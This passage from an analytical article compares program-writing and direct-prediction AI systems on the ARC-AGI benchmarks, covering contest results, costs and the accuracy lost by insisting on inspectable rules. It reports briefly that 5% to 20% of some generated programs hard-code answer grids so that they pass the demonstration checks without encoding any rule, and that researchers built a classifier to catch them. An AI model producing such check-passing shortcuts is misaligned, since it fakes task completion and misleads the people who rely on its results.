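SOAR's best-known result, 52%, pools up to 30,000 programs per puzzle from all five models. The models also train on the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs in two extra rounds, with a separate search before each round, so the final answer appears to depend on up to 18,000 programs per puzzle from each model, or 90,000 in all. (A search ends early on easy puzzles, once 100 programs fit every example.) SOAR uses small models, which need little compute per sample, and improves them, but it doesn't use fewer samples than Greenblatt did.

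### Trelis tries it on ARC-AGI-2

Trelis, a small AI company, spent about three months trying to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 under the contest's limits of 12 hours and four modest graphics processors. Its account of the attempt, *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports a best score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two of 120 puzzles.

The difficulty started with the training data. Trelis spent thousands of dollars having stronger models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, write programs to train SOAR on. They produced fully correct programs for eight of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. SOAR learns from successes, so this gave it little to work with, and Trelis saw no clear benefit from relabelling the failures.

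Revision didn't help Trelis either. With the same number of attempts, sampling new programs always did at least as well, although revision had more than doubled the score of SOAR's smallest model on ARC-AGI-1. Trelis's explanation is that revision becomes worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of programs, when sampling more adds little. Its best entry sampled 64 programs and made 32 revisions per puzzle, about a sixtieth as many attempts as SOAR.

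The same reasoning counts against training during the contest. Such training makes rare correct programs more common, but a system that has already sampled one can submit that program's output. SOAR's equal-computing comparison tested training on other puzzles beforehand, so the two findings are compatible. Training is worthwhile when the model will be used on many more puzzles, and much less so when only the puzzles it has just searched remain.

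There were also two practical problems. The first was that between 5% and 20% of the programs contained parts of the answer grids written out cell by cell, which can pass every demonstration pair without containing any rule. A person would spot most of these at once, but simple text filters did not, so Lewis Hemens, who worked on the project, had to build a classifier to catch them. The second was that nobody can tell in advance whether a program will loop forever or fill the machine's memory, and Trelis never completely stopped its test runs from crashing.

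Python may be part of the trouble. Hemens wrote a program by hand for one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and found it much harder than solving the puzzle. Some irregular shapes are easy to point at but tedious to define cell by cell. As a counterexample, Trelis notes that Eric Pang's system, which also writes Python, scored in the high twenties on ARC-AGI-2 with a much stronger model.

Trelis then switched to a Tiny Recursive Model, the small network that predicts grids directly, and scored 6.67% on the same set. Under the same contest rules, the same team solved eight puzzles with the opaque network and two with the inspectable system. The numbers are tiny, but few comparisons of an inspectable and an opaque system are this closely matched.

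### What better models made cheaper

Pourcel and colleagues also asked commercial models for a single Python program per puzzle, with no search. GPT-4.1 solved 8% of the public evaluation set and Claude 4 Sonnet 21%. Two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, solved more, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 33% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38%. By the formula above, GPT-4o needed about 2,000 programs per puzzle to reach 38%. Within a year, most of the need for thousands of programs had disappeared, which suggests that Greenblatt's search needed them because GPT-4o was weak, not because program-writing requires them. Part of the improvement may come from public solutions in the newer models' training data.

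A reasoning model also uses more computation to write one program than GPT-4o does. ARC Prize found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for GPT-4o, and thinks such models may search through lines of reasoning before they answer. Some of the search has probably moved from discarded programs into this reasoning. The drop from 2,000 programs to one therefore overstates the saving, and the dollar cost is a better measure.

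The dollar cost has fallen too. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Pang's system at 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for an estimated $2.56 per puzzle. If Greenblatt's verified run cost about $18 per puzzle, Pang's system, which also writes Python, scored 34 points higher for about a seventh of the cost. According to ARC Prize (2025), the system builds a library of program parts as it runs, so that later searches can reuse them.

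Each extra point gained through search takes many more samples than the last. Better models start with higher scores, but further samples still bring diminishing returns. The pattern isn't peculiar to programs, since ARC Prize saw the same logarithmic curve in OpenAI's results for o1 on competition mathematics, where the model answers without writing a program. If both kinds of system face similar curves, diminishing returns raise the cost of both and add little to the difference between them.

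A system that writes programs still has to choose among them and run them. SOAR's pooled search found a program with the right answer for 57.25% of the puzzles but, by voting, submitted the right answer for only 52%. Running code written by a model also requires time limits, memory limits and a way to recover from crashes. Pang told Trelis that he too had struggled to build an environment for this, even with one of the strongest models of 2025.

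## The same network trained to write programs and to predict answers

Trelis's two systems used different networks, and Greenblatt's search and the MindsAI predictor had even less in common. When such systems score differently, the cause may be the network or its training rather than the decision to write programs. Li and colleagues removed most of these other causes by training two copies of one open language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same puzzles. They trained one copy to write a Python program for each puzzle and the other to write the output grid.

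### From 160 solved puzzles to 400,000

Training the program-writer requires many thousands of puzzles with known solutions, but ARC has only 400 public training tasks. Li and colleagues began by solving 100 of those by hand. For each one, they wrote an English description, a Python function that turns the input into the output, and another function that generates new inputs. The input generator matters because a random grid rarely suits a given rule. If the puzzle is to restore a repeating pattern hidden behind black patches, the generator has to draw a repeating pattern and cover parts of it.

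A language model then wrote new descriptions that recombined ideas from these. For each new description, a model was given the code of similar hand-solved puzzles and wrote the two functions, which were run to produce the grids. Li and colleagues discarded puzzles whose code crashed, gave different outputs on different runs, or left every input unchanged. This gave them 100,000 puzzles for their first experiments. They then solved 60 more tasks by hand, chosen because the early models did poorly on them, and generated a set of 200,000 puzzles. Their largest set, with 400,000 puzzles, combined all this data with examples from Hodel's generators.

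Accuracy kept rising with more generated puzzles but soon levelled off with more hand-solved ones. The manual work was therefore limited and needed doing only once, and both copies of the network benefited from it.

Training raises the probability that the network gives to the correct text. With demonstration pairs D, test input x, correct output y and correct program f, the two copies minimise

direct predictor: −log p(y | D, x)

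program-writer: −log p(f | D, x).

To answer a puzzle, the direct predictor uses beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial grids as it generates the output and returns the most probable finished ones. The program-writer samples up to 20,000 programs and keeps those that reproduce every demonstration pair. Li and colleagues picked among these at random in the early experiments, and in the later ones they treated the programs' outputs as votes for the answer.

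The two copies weren't trained in exactly the same way. Training updated all of the direct predictor's weights but, in most runs, only a small set of added weights in the program-writer. The largest dataset also includes 100,000 puzzles that only the direct predictor used.

### Similar scores on different puzzles

The table gives the share of puzzles solved within two attempts. All rows except the last refer to the 400 public evaluation tasks. Only the direct predictor received test-time training, in which the network updates its weights on a task's own examples before it answers.

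| Run | Programs per task | Program-writer | Direct predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4o mini | 2,048 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4 | 2,048 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000 puzzles | 10,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |
| 200,000 puzzles, test-time training | 10,000 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 400,000 puzzles, test-time training and reranking | 20,000 | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
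| Reduced version, public tasks | 384 | 14% | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Reduced version, private tasks | 384 | 4% | 18% | 19% |

Neither method always scores higher. Having a stronger model write the puzzle descriptions was enough to put the program-writer ahead, because the better data raised its score by almost eight points and the direct predictor's by less than two.

The combined system tries programs first and uses the direct predictor only if no program fits. In the first row, the two separate scores add up to 24.6%, while the combined system solved 19.5%. The tasks that both copies solved therefore make up at most about 5% of the total, so most of the tasks each copy solved were ones the other did not solve.

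Two networks will solve somewhat different puzzles by chance alone. To test whether chance explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained many program-writing and direct-predicting networks from different random starting points. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but there was no such agreement between the two kinds. If the form of the answer made no difference, a split this sharp would occur less than 0.4% of the time.

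Li and colleagues also tested both methods on ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles that each illustrate one idea. Programs did best on counting, and direct prediction did best on perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. One program in the paper counts the squares of each colour and draws bars of matching heights. A network that writes such a grid cell by cell has to get every height exactly right, because ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid. Trelis found that programs have more trouble with irregular shapes.

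Programs also did better when a puzzle combined several ideas. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this to exact execution, since errors build up when one approximate step feeds into another. If a network gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets five in a row right only 77% of the time.

The two methods may not keep solving different puzzles. Li and colleagues point out that, in theory, they should converge given unlimited training data, because networks of this type can approximate any function. The overlap may already have grown in their largest run, where up to 24 of the program-writer's 38 points could come from puzzles that the direct predictor also solved. Once a direct predictor solves 90% of a benchmark, writing programs can add at most ten points.

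### More computing, and much less

The program-writer's accuracy rose almost steadily as Li and colleagues sampled more programs. It solved 14% of the public tasks with 384 programs and 38% with 20,000, a gain of about four percentage points per doubling if the underlying model was the same. Greenblatt gained about three points per doubling.

The direct predictor needs a different way to use extra computing, because it can't test its answers. Li and colleagues hid the output of one demonstration pair at a time and used that pair as a test question. They made ten variations of each question, for example by rotating grids or swapping colours, which gave about 12,000 practice questions from the 400 evaluation tasks. Training on these and 10,000 other puzzles raised the direct predictor's score from 29.1% to 39.3%. They also had it solve flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle and favoured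 the most common answer. This reranking raised the score to 43.0%.

Some of those gains were on puzzles that programs already solved. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that, without reranking, test-time training added 10 points to the direct predictor but only 6.5 to the combined system.

The full system needed too much compute for the private test on Kaggle. For the reduced version, Li and colleagues dropped test-time training, kept only three candidate grids in the beam search, and drew a few hundred programs (the paper gives both 336 and 384). The direct predictor solved 18 of the 100 private tasks and the program-writing model solved four, although program-writing had looked competitive with 20,000 samples per puzzle.

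### The accuracy gap at equal cost

The paper gives no price or running time per task, so its figures don't yield an exact accuracy gap for the same amount of computing, but they do allow an estimate of its range at the direct predictor's smaller budget. The direct predictor's three candidate grids contain at most about 2,800 tokens, whereas the program-writer's 384 programs, at perhaps 500 tokens each, come to more than 190,000. Despite generating far more text, the program-writer scored 14 points lower on the private tasks. With only the direct predictor's budget, it would presumably have scored below 4%, which puts the gap between 14 and 18 points.

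The computing used in the largest run can only be estimated roughly. At 500 tokens each, 20,000 programs come to 10 million tokens per task. Test-time training went through 22,000 puzzles three times, or 165 puzzle readings for each of the 400 tasks. If a puzzle is 3,000 tokens long and learning from it takes three times as much computing as reading it, that equals about 1.5 million tokens per task. On these assumptions, the program-writer used roughly seven times as much computing and still scored five points lower. If each doubling of the number of programs adds four points, it would need a little over twice as many programs to match the accuracy of test-time training, and so about 15 times as much computing. The assumed lengths of programs and puzzles could each be wrong by a factor of two.

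### Two earlier verdicts

Li and colleagues present their result as contradicting two earlier positions, one favouring writing programs and the other favouring direct prediction. Jacob Devlin and colleagues held the first. Their paper *RobustFill* compares two nearly identical networks on 205 spreadsheet problems, such as rewriting a full name with the surname first. Each network saw four examples and had to get six further cases right. The program-writer solved 81% of the problems when it could test 100 candidate programs, while the direct predictor solved 53%. With only one candidate program, the two scored about the same, so the program-writer's lead came from testing many candidates.

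That search was also fast. A stronger version of the program-writer, which solved 89% of the problems, took about 0.3 seconds per problem with 100 candidates. But its programs were written in a small language made for editing text, and spreadsheet problems have few of the fuzzy perceptual rules that appear in ARC. Li and colleagues attribute their different result to the wider range of rules in ARC.

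The scoring method also favoured programs. A program usually got all six cases right or none, while the direct predictor got only some right in a third of the problems. Counting each case separately reduced the program-writer's lead from 28 points to 10. Devlin and colleagues suggest that someone filling a whole column would want the consistency of a program, while someone accepting suggestions one cell at a time might prefer whichever method gets more cells right.

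Jack Cole and his MindsAI teammates took the opposite view, arguing in a 2024 interview for direct prediction with test-time training. Cole and Osman (2025) give their reasons in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. They consider ARC puzzles more perceptual than quantitative, and argue that a person can usually solve a puzzle faster than write a program for it, because the program must spell out every detail and work on every possible input. They accept that being able to run and test a program is an advantage, but in their initial trials code did worse than direct answers.

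Their own network scored 5% on the private set without any test-time help. Voting over rotated and flipped copies of each puzzle raised the score to 13%, and adding test-time training raised it to 39%. A later version reached 58%. The network learned better when it also had to name the operations behind each generated training puzzle, so even a direct predictor can benefit from practice at stating rules.

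Li and colleagues' results partly support Cole's team, since test-time training put the direct predictor ahead in the largest run. Programs added less when the direct predictor was stronger, but they still added almost 14 points, so the results don't support doing without them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025) report 53.0% on the public tasks with test-time training alone and 61.9% when it was combined with program synthesis.

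### A test with equal time

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) gave both approaches the same hardware and three minutes per puzzle. Ouellette built 14 training rules and seven test rules from the same basic operations, such as recolouring, flipping and shifting a grid, but the test rules combined those operations in new ways. One system searched for programs in a hand-built language, running each instruction and examining the resulting grid before choosing the next. The other was the direct predictor with test-time training that had taken second place in the 2024 contest. Ouellette retrained it from scratch so that neither system had seen other data.

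The program search was better at finding new combinations of operations. Ouellette suggests that test-time training mostly helps a network use what it has already learned, and does less to help it combine operations in new ways. His result fits Li and colleagues' finding that programs do better on puzzles that involve several ideas.

The test suited program search, though. The language could express every rule by construction, which removed the main weakness of hand-built languages, and the direct predictor had to work without the pretraining it normally relies on. Writing programs was also not enough by itself. Another system that used GPT-4.1 mini to write and revise Python struggled with all but the most trivial puzzles in the same three minutes.

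Later work on harder versions of ARC has mostly built on the finding that the two methods are complementary. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cites that finding as a reason to combine them. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 that can write a game's rules as code but doesn't have to.

### How many answers come with a program

A combined system gives inspectable rules for only some of its answers. In the largest run, programs account for 38 of the 56.8 points, so about two thirds of the correct answers come with a rule to read. The direct predictor produces the rest, on almost 19% of all tasks, without a rule. AlexNot's combination with NVARC has the same limitation.

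Reducing the budget also reduces the share of solutions that can be inspected. In the Kaggle version, programs account for only four of the 19 private tasks solved. The direct predictor takes over whenever the search fails, so a developer who samples fewer programs to save money may lose most of the readable rules with little change in the score.

The system can label which answers come with programs, because it uses the direct predictor only when no program fits. A cautious user who accepted only those answers would score 38% in the largest run, five points below the direct predictor and 19 below the combined system. The 19-point gap is the more realistic measure of the accuracy lost to the strict preference, since a competitor without that preference would use both methods.

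The uninspected answers tend to involve perceptual rules that are hard to put into code, so reading the available programs gives little assurance about how the network handles the rest.

Some programs produce an answer without containing a real rule, like the ones with written-out grids that Trelis had to filter. Pourcel and colleagues found the same fault in some of SOAR's programs, though they say these are easy to identify by checking whether a program's outputs appear in its own code.

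The methods can also be combined so that every answer comes from a program. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes a system that runs several candidate programs on the test input and has a language model predict which of their outputs is right. The language model's choice remains opaque, but a reader can inspect the program that produced the chosen output. Such a system needs at least one correct program among its candidates, so it cannot solve the puzzles that only a direct predictor can solve.

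## A contest with a fixed computing budget: ARC Prize, 2024 to 2026

The ARC Prize contest on Kaggle gives every team the same hardware for the same number of hours and scores only the answer grids. A readable program earns no extra credit, so teams have a reason to build systems that write programs only if they expect to solve more puzzles that way. The results show how inspectable systems fare when computing is scarce and inspectability is not rewarded.

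Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, teams must publish their code to win a prize. Publishing the code doesn't let people read the rule a neural network has learned, however.

### What the budget allows

Since the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, each entry has had four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, no internet access and at most twelve hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026). Scores on the 120 semi-private tasks determine the standings during the contest, and scores on the 120 private tasks decide the prizes. The time limit allows an average of at most twelve processor-minutes per task. ARC Prize put the cost in 2025 at $0.20 per task, or $48 for a full run, which is $1 per processor-hour.

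The 2024 contest also ran offline with capped computing, on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The cap covers only the run, so teams can train their models for as long as they like beforehand. This helps any method that can do most of its learning in advance.

### How test-time training works

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA won in 2025 as the team NVARC. They used a language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, and followed a design that another team, the ARChitects, had used in 2024. NVARC later released a version of its system, and Nguyen and Trinh reran it and described its steps.

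NVARC had cut the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a line break, so it could write little besides grids. They trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles. A language model had written about 90% of these puzzles, along with the code that generated their grids. The winning model, though opaque, therefore learned largely from the output of programs, as Li and colleagues' direct predictor had.

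During the contest, the system does the following for each task:

1. It attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the network. It makes 128 copies of the demonstrations by combining eight rotations and mirrorings with 16 recolourings, and trains the adapter on them once. In one copy of the blue-and-red puzzle, for example, purple cells might turn into checkerboards of green and orange.
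2. It presents the test input in 16 such variations. For each one, the network writes the answer cell by cell, and the system drops any partial grid whose probability falls below 0.2.
3. It converts the surviving grids back to the original colours and orientation, and measures how probable the network finds each of them in eight new variations.
4. It submits the two grids with the highest scores, where

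score = number of variations in which the search found the grid − average of −log p over the eight new variations.

A grid that appears in 12 variations with an average of 0.5 scores 11.5, while one that appears in three with an average of 0.3 scores 2.7.

The threshold of 0.2 keeps the search short. The probabilities of different grids cannot add up to more than 1, so at most five can survive in each variation. The threshold also requires the network to assign very high probabilities. A 20-by-20 answer stays above 0.2 only if the chosen colours have an average probability of more than 99.6% per cell.

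For a few minutes, until the system resets it for the next task, the adapter contains something like the puzzle's rule, but only as numbers that nobody can interpret. Agreement between variations is also a weaker check than running a program on the demonstration pairs, because a network that has learned the wrong rule may give the same wrong answer in every orientation.

Still, the method is effective. In Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks. It scored 10.42% when they skipped test-time training and the search and instead had a larger model choose among its sampled answers. The method also uses most of the computing budget, taking between 517 and 1,371 seconds per task on one L4 GPU, while the contest allows an average of 720.

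### Where program search placed in 2024 and 2025

| Contest | Entry | Private score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI | 55.5% | Direct prediction with test-time training |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | Direct prediction with test-time training |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | Agnis Liukis | 40% | Program search in a hand-built language |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% | Direct prediction with test-time training |
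| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | Direct prediction by masked diffusion |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | MindsAI | 12.64% | Direct prediction with test-time training |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | Lonnie | 6.67% | Not stated in the official results |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | Not stated in the official results |

MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, as Chollet and colleagues explain.

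The leading teams of 2025 all started from some version of test-time training. ARC Prize describes NVARC's entry as an improved ARChitects-style model combined with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. MindsAI added new pretraining techniques and combined answers from many variations of each puzzle. The ARChitects (2025) first reused computation to make their old system's scoring step 5.8 times faster, which let them score each candidate in 32 variations instead of eight. This took them to 16.94% on the public leaderboard in August. They decided this wasn't enough and switched to masked diffusion, in which a network fills in the whole grid over repeated passes instead of writing it cell by cell, but the new model still produced no human-readable rule.

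None of the top three entries in 2025 used program search. Barbadillo's entry may have used programs, since his paper discusses combining search with learning, but even the fourth-placed entry finished 17 points behind NVARC. At $0.20 per task, the best opaque system in the contest therefore beat the best program-writer by at least 17 points in accuracy. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical runs of NVARC's system, the scores had a standard deviation of about two points, so chance could explain much of the difference between second and third place but not a 17-point gap.

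Program search did better in the paper prizes, whose judges reward ideas as well as scores. SOAR won second prize in 2025, and Pang's Python-writing system and Joffe and Eliasmith's solver were runners-up.

Nguyen and Trinh's repeated runs also suggest that combining AlexNot with NVARC helped less than it appeared to. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, so probably on the semi-private tasks, where the released NVARC model averages 28.96% by itself. If Case and Danger used a similar version of NVARC, AlexNot added between two and three points, which could be chance.

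### The 2026 winners

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, and that Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed the 85% target and shared a $150,000 bonus.

It is unclear from these scores whether the top systems write programs, predict grids or do both. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which would fit any of the three. The winning solutions are open source, so someone could find out by reading the code, but until then the 91.25% is not evidence for either approach.

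If Chen's system submits the outputs of programs, the most accurate entry in 2026 is again inspectable, as in 2020, and the contest shows no interpretability tax. If the system predicts grids directly, the size of the tax depends on the score of the best entry that writes programs, which could be 90% or 30%.

### An entrant that asked for programs

Nguyen and Trinh's own entry scored much lower, 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, but they describe exactly how it uses programs. They used two open reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

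The first, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote no Python unprompted in any of its 344 attempts at the public puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh therefore added a cue after each answer for the model to write the same transformation as a Python function. They ran the function on the demonstration pairs, and if it reproduced them all, its output took precedence over the grid the model had written directly.

Writing programs at first lowered the semi-private score from 26.81% to 21.39%. Nguyen and Trinh had asked for the program in a separate request, so the model had to reread about 55,000 tokens each time, which took 1.8 of the twelve hours. They then had the model write the program in the same request as the answer. Programs now took up only 4.5% of the generated tokens and, in a test on 172 public inputs, corrected nine answers without making any correct answer wrong. On the hidden tasks, consecutive versions of the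 system scored 33.61% without programs and 37.22% with them, so the programs probably helped, though each score comes from a single run.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model that activates only a small part of its network for each token. They gave it a tool, which it could use up to twice per attempt, that runs a draft program on the demonstration pairs and reports the errors. In twelve-hour rehearsals on the public puzzles, the version with the tool solved 104 of the 172 test inputs and the version without it solved 103. After about six hours, they had solved 98 and 91 respectively. Testing programs before answering therefore did not reduce accuracy at the same budget.

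In the rehearsal with the tool, the model found a program that fitted every demonstration pair for only 112 of the 172 inputs, so a reader would not get a program for every answer. Some of those programs were also wrong. With Qwen3.8-27B, 76 of 98 fitting programs gave the right output on the test input in one experiment, and 27 of 37 did in another. About a quarter of the fitting programs were wrong, compared with 9% in Li and colleagues' experiments on the easier ARC-AGI-1. On harder puzzles, fitting the demonstration pairs is weaker evidence that a program is right, so people have more to gain from reading it.

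If three quarters of the 112 programs were right, they would account for about 84 correct answers. A user who accepted only answers backed by a fitting program would then score about 49%, compared with 60% for the whole system. This 11-point loss is a rough estimate, but it is smaller than the 19-point loss from the same policy in Li and colleagues' largest run.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried to improve NVARC's grid-predicting model with rules written in a hand-built language. They built 12,000 small programs, checked that no two behaved the same, and used them to generate almost 96,000 puzzles. Training on these puzzles never improved the average score on the hidden tasks. Training on puzzles from a similar generator, built from 72 short programs, raised the model's accuracy on new puzzles from that generator from 5.8% to 61.7%. But the number of real ARC-AGI-2 inputs it solved fell from nine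 to eight out of 47, because the model had learned the language's rules and ARC-AGI-2 mostly uses others.

*ARCANA* (2026) presents a program-writing system with only 48 million parameters and reports a score of 32.5% under the 2026 limits. Removing test-time training lowered its accuracy by 7.5%, so program-writing systems can benefit from the technique too. The score needs independent confirmation because it is self-reported and the paper's comparison misidentifies NVARC's Qwen3 model as a LongT5 network.

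### Small transformers trained from scratch

The cheapest opaque competitors of 2026 don't start from a language model. Vakde's transformer, which scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for 67 cents, starts with random weights and trains jointly on the training puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle has its own learned label, a list of numbers the network uses to select which rule to apply.

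Cognizant's network took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 to reach about 76% on the same tasks, but a faster configuration reached about 44% in 17 minutes. At an assumed $2.50 per hour, the faster run costs 71 cents, almost the same as Vakde's. Eight such networks together reached about 80% on ARC-AGI-1 and 22% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant had originally set out to build a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search toward the right grid. The search gave disappointing results, but the network built to supply it with candidate answers solved the puzzles well directly.

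The cost of inspectability can be estimated by comparing these networks with program-writing systems of roughly equal accuracy. At $2.50 an hour, Cognizant's network, which scored 76%, costs about 2.6 cents per task. Pang's Python-writing system scored about the same but cost an estimated $2.56 per task, about 100 times as much. The real ratio may be smaller, because Cognizant's network came later and its score is on the easier public tasks.

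Part of the saving also comes from solving 400 puzzles in one run. Someone with a single new puzzle would still have to pay for most of a training run like Vakde's. Even then, 67 cents is about a quarter of what Pang's system costs per puzzle, but Vakde's network is much less accurate.

Small networks have improved on ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. NVARC's released model, which has about fifty times as many parameters, averages a lower score on the semi-private tasks.

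ARC Prize says that some networks of this kind, including the Tiny Recursive Model, train their weights to represent a program that solves the task. On that view, training is a kind of program search that gradually adjusts weights instead of trying candidate programs. But nobody can read the resulting "program" or repair a line of it, so these networks count as opaque systems for the purposes of the interpretability tax.

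### Does the cap favour direct prediction?

A limit of $0.20 per task is very tight for a system that samples thousands of programs. Greenblatt's verified run probably cost about $18 per puzzle, or 90 times the limit, and Pang's system costs about 13 times the limit. Li and colleagues' program-writing system lost more than half its accuracy when they cut its samples to fit the contest. At least with systems like these, a company with a commercial budget would face a smaller accuracy gap than a contestant.

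It is hard to say how much smaller. On the contest's hardware, Nguyen and Trinh's Qwen3.8-27B generates about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 88,000 per puzzle. That would be enough for about 175 programs per puzzle, at 500 tokens each and with no reasoning beforehand. Greenblatt used about 2,000, and at his rate of three points per doubling, the difference amounts to ten or eleven points. He measured that rate on ARC-AGI-1, and the gain per doubling is probably lower on harder puzzles. Even at his rate, the extra samples alone would not have closed the 17-point gap of 2025.

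A larger budget would also pay for better models, but the contest bans internet access, so entrants can't use them. With the commercial model Grok-4, Pang's system scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the comparison in *ARCANA*, slightly more than NVARC's 24.03%. So the contest's 17-point gap is partly because program-writing systems had to use weaker models that could run offline.

But lifting the cap helps opaque systems too. Nguyen and Trinh cite an ARC Prize Foundation test in which Qwen3.8-27B, run without the time limit, scored 42.4% on the semi-private tasks at $0.45 per task. Their own first full-effort runs under the contest limit scored 26.81%. The model was answering directly, and roughly doubling the allowance raised its score by about 15 points. When the limit cut its reasoning short and forced an answer, that answer was right only 8% of the time. The cap therefore penalises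 long reasoning as well as repeated sampling, and favours systems like NVARC's, which learn most of what they need before the timed run begins.

The objection is strongest against the results of 2024 and 2025, when systems that wrote programs usually sampled a great many of them. A reasoning model that works out the rule first needs to write only one or two programs, and in Nguyen and Trinh's system writing them used less than a twentieth of the tokens.

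## Reasoning models that answer in code, in English or directly

By the end of 2024, the strongest rival to searching over Python programs was a reasoning model that worked through the puzzle at length and then wrote the answer grid directly. This opaque approach also took a lot of compute. The model that set the ARC-AGI-1 record that December used hundreds of thousands of tokens on each puzzle.

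### What o3-preview cost

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 model in two modes. In the low-compute mode, the model drew six samples per task and solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private tasks, at about $27 per task. In the high-compute mode, it drew 1,024 samples per task and solved 87.5%, at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task for the same kind of work. Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

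The often-quoted figure of $200 per task for the low-compute mode refers to the same run. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so ARC Prize estimates the preview's cost by multiplying its token count by another model's price. The run used 33.5 million tokens, or 335,000 per puzzle, which comes to $27 per puzzle at o3-pro's price of $80 per million. ARC Prize had earlier used o1-pro's price, and one line of its table still seems to use it. That line works out at about $600 per million tokens, which would put the cost at $201 per puzzle.

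The size of the tax depends on which price is used for o3-preview. Two weeks earlier, Berman's Python system had scored 53.6% for at most $20 per puzzle. If o3-preview cost $27, a developer who insisted on programs gave up 22 points at a fairly similar cost. If it cost $200, it was at least ten times as expensive as Berman's system, and he could have spent the difference on more samples. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

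More sampling had diminishing returns here too. The high-compute mode used 170 times as many tokens and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's Python search gained about three points per doubling, though it started from a much lower score, where points are easier to gain.

### Chollet's conjecture about o3

Chollet suggested that o3-preview was expensive because it, too, was searching for programs. In his view, each chain of reasoning is a program written in plain language that lists the steps for solving the puzzle. o3-preview searches among many of these lists, probably with a second model rating how promising they are, and then carries out the steps itself. He compared this to the way DeepMind's AlphaZero searches possible moves in a board game.

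ARC Prize presented this as conjecture, since OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. Both modes used about 56,000 tokens per sample, and the high-compute mode cost more because it drew more samples. These counts don't settle whether o3 searched within each sample, because a model that wrote a single long line of reasoning without any search could produce the same counts.

If Chollet is right, the December 2024 comparison was between two kinds of program search, one in Python and one in English. He pointed out that a computer can't run steps written in English and compare the result with the demonstration pairs, so another model has to judge the steps, and it may judge them wrongly on unfamiliar puzzles. He also argued that the system can't teach itself by trial and error as AlphaZero did, and relies on examples of reasoning that people have written and labelled.

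Reasoning can be hard to inspect even when it is called a program. On one puzzle, ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Anyone could read 96 tokens in a minute, but 138,000 is as long as a 230-page thesis. Such text also may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

### How quickly direct answers became cheap

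Eleven months after the o3-preview test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The cost of scoring about 75% had fallen 55-fold, or 400-fold if o3-preview cost $200 per task.

Smaller models had by then matched the Python searches of 2024 at a tiny fraction of their cost. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* lists GPT-5 mini at 54.3% on ARC-AGI-1 for 12 cents per task. Berman's Python system had scored slightly less, with a spending limit of $20. The forum post lists xAI's Grok 4 Fast at 48.5% for three cents, several points above Greenblatt's search at roughly $18. These cost differences reflect newer models as well as the move away from writing programs, so they greatly overstate the interpretability tax at any one date, but they do show how quickly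 measurements of it become outdated.

### Berman replaces Python with English

About ten months after his Python system, Berman returned to the top of the leaderboard with a system that evolves written instructions. He says in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that Python "hits a wall" on ARC-AGI-2. Many of the benchmark's rules depend on context and on recognising loosely defined patterns, and a function that spells them out is long and breaks easily.

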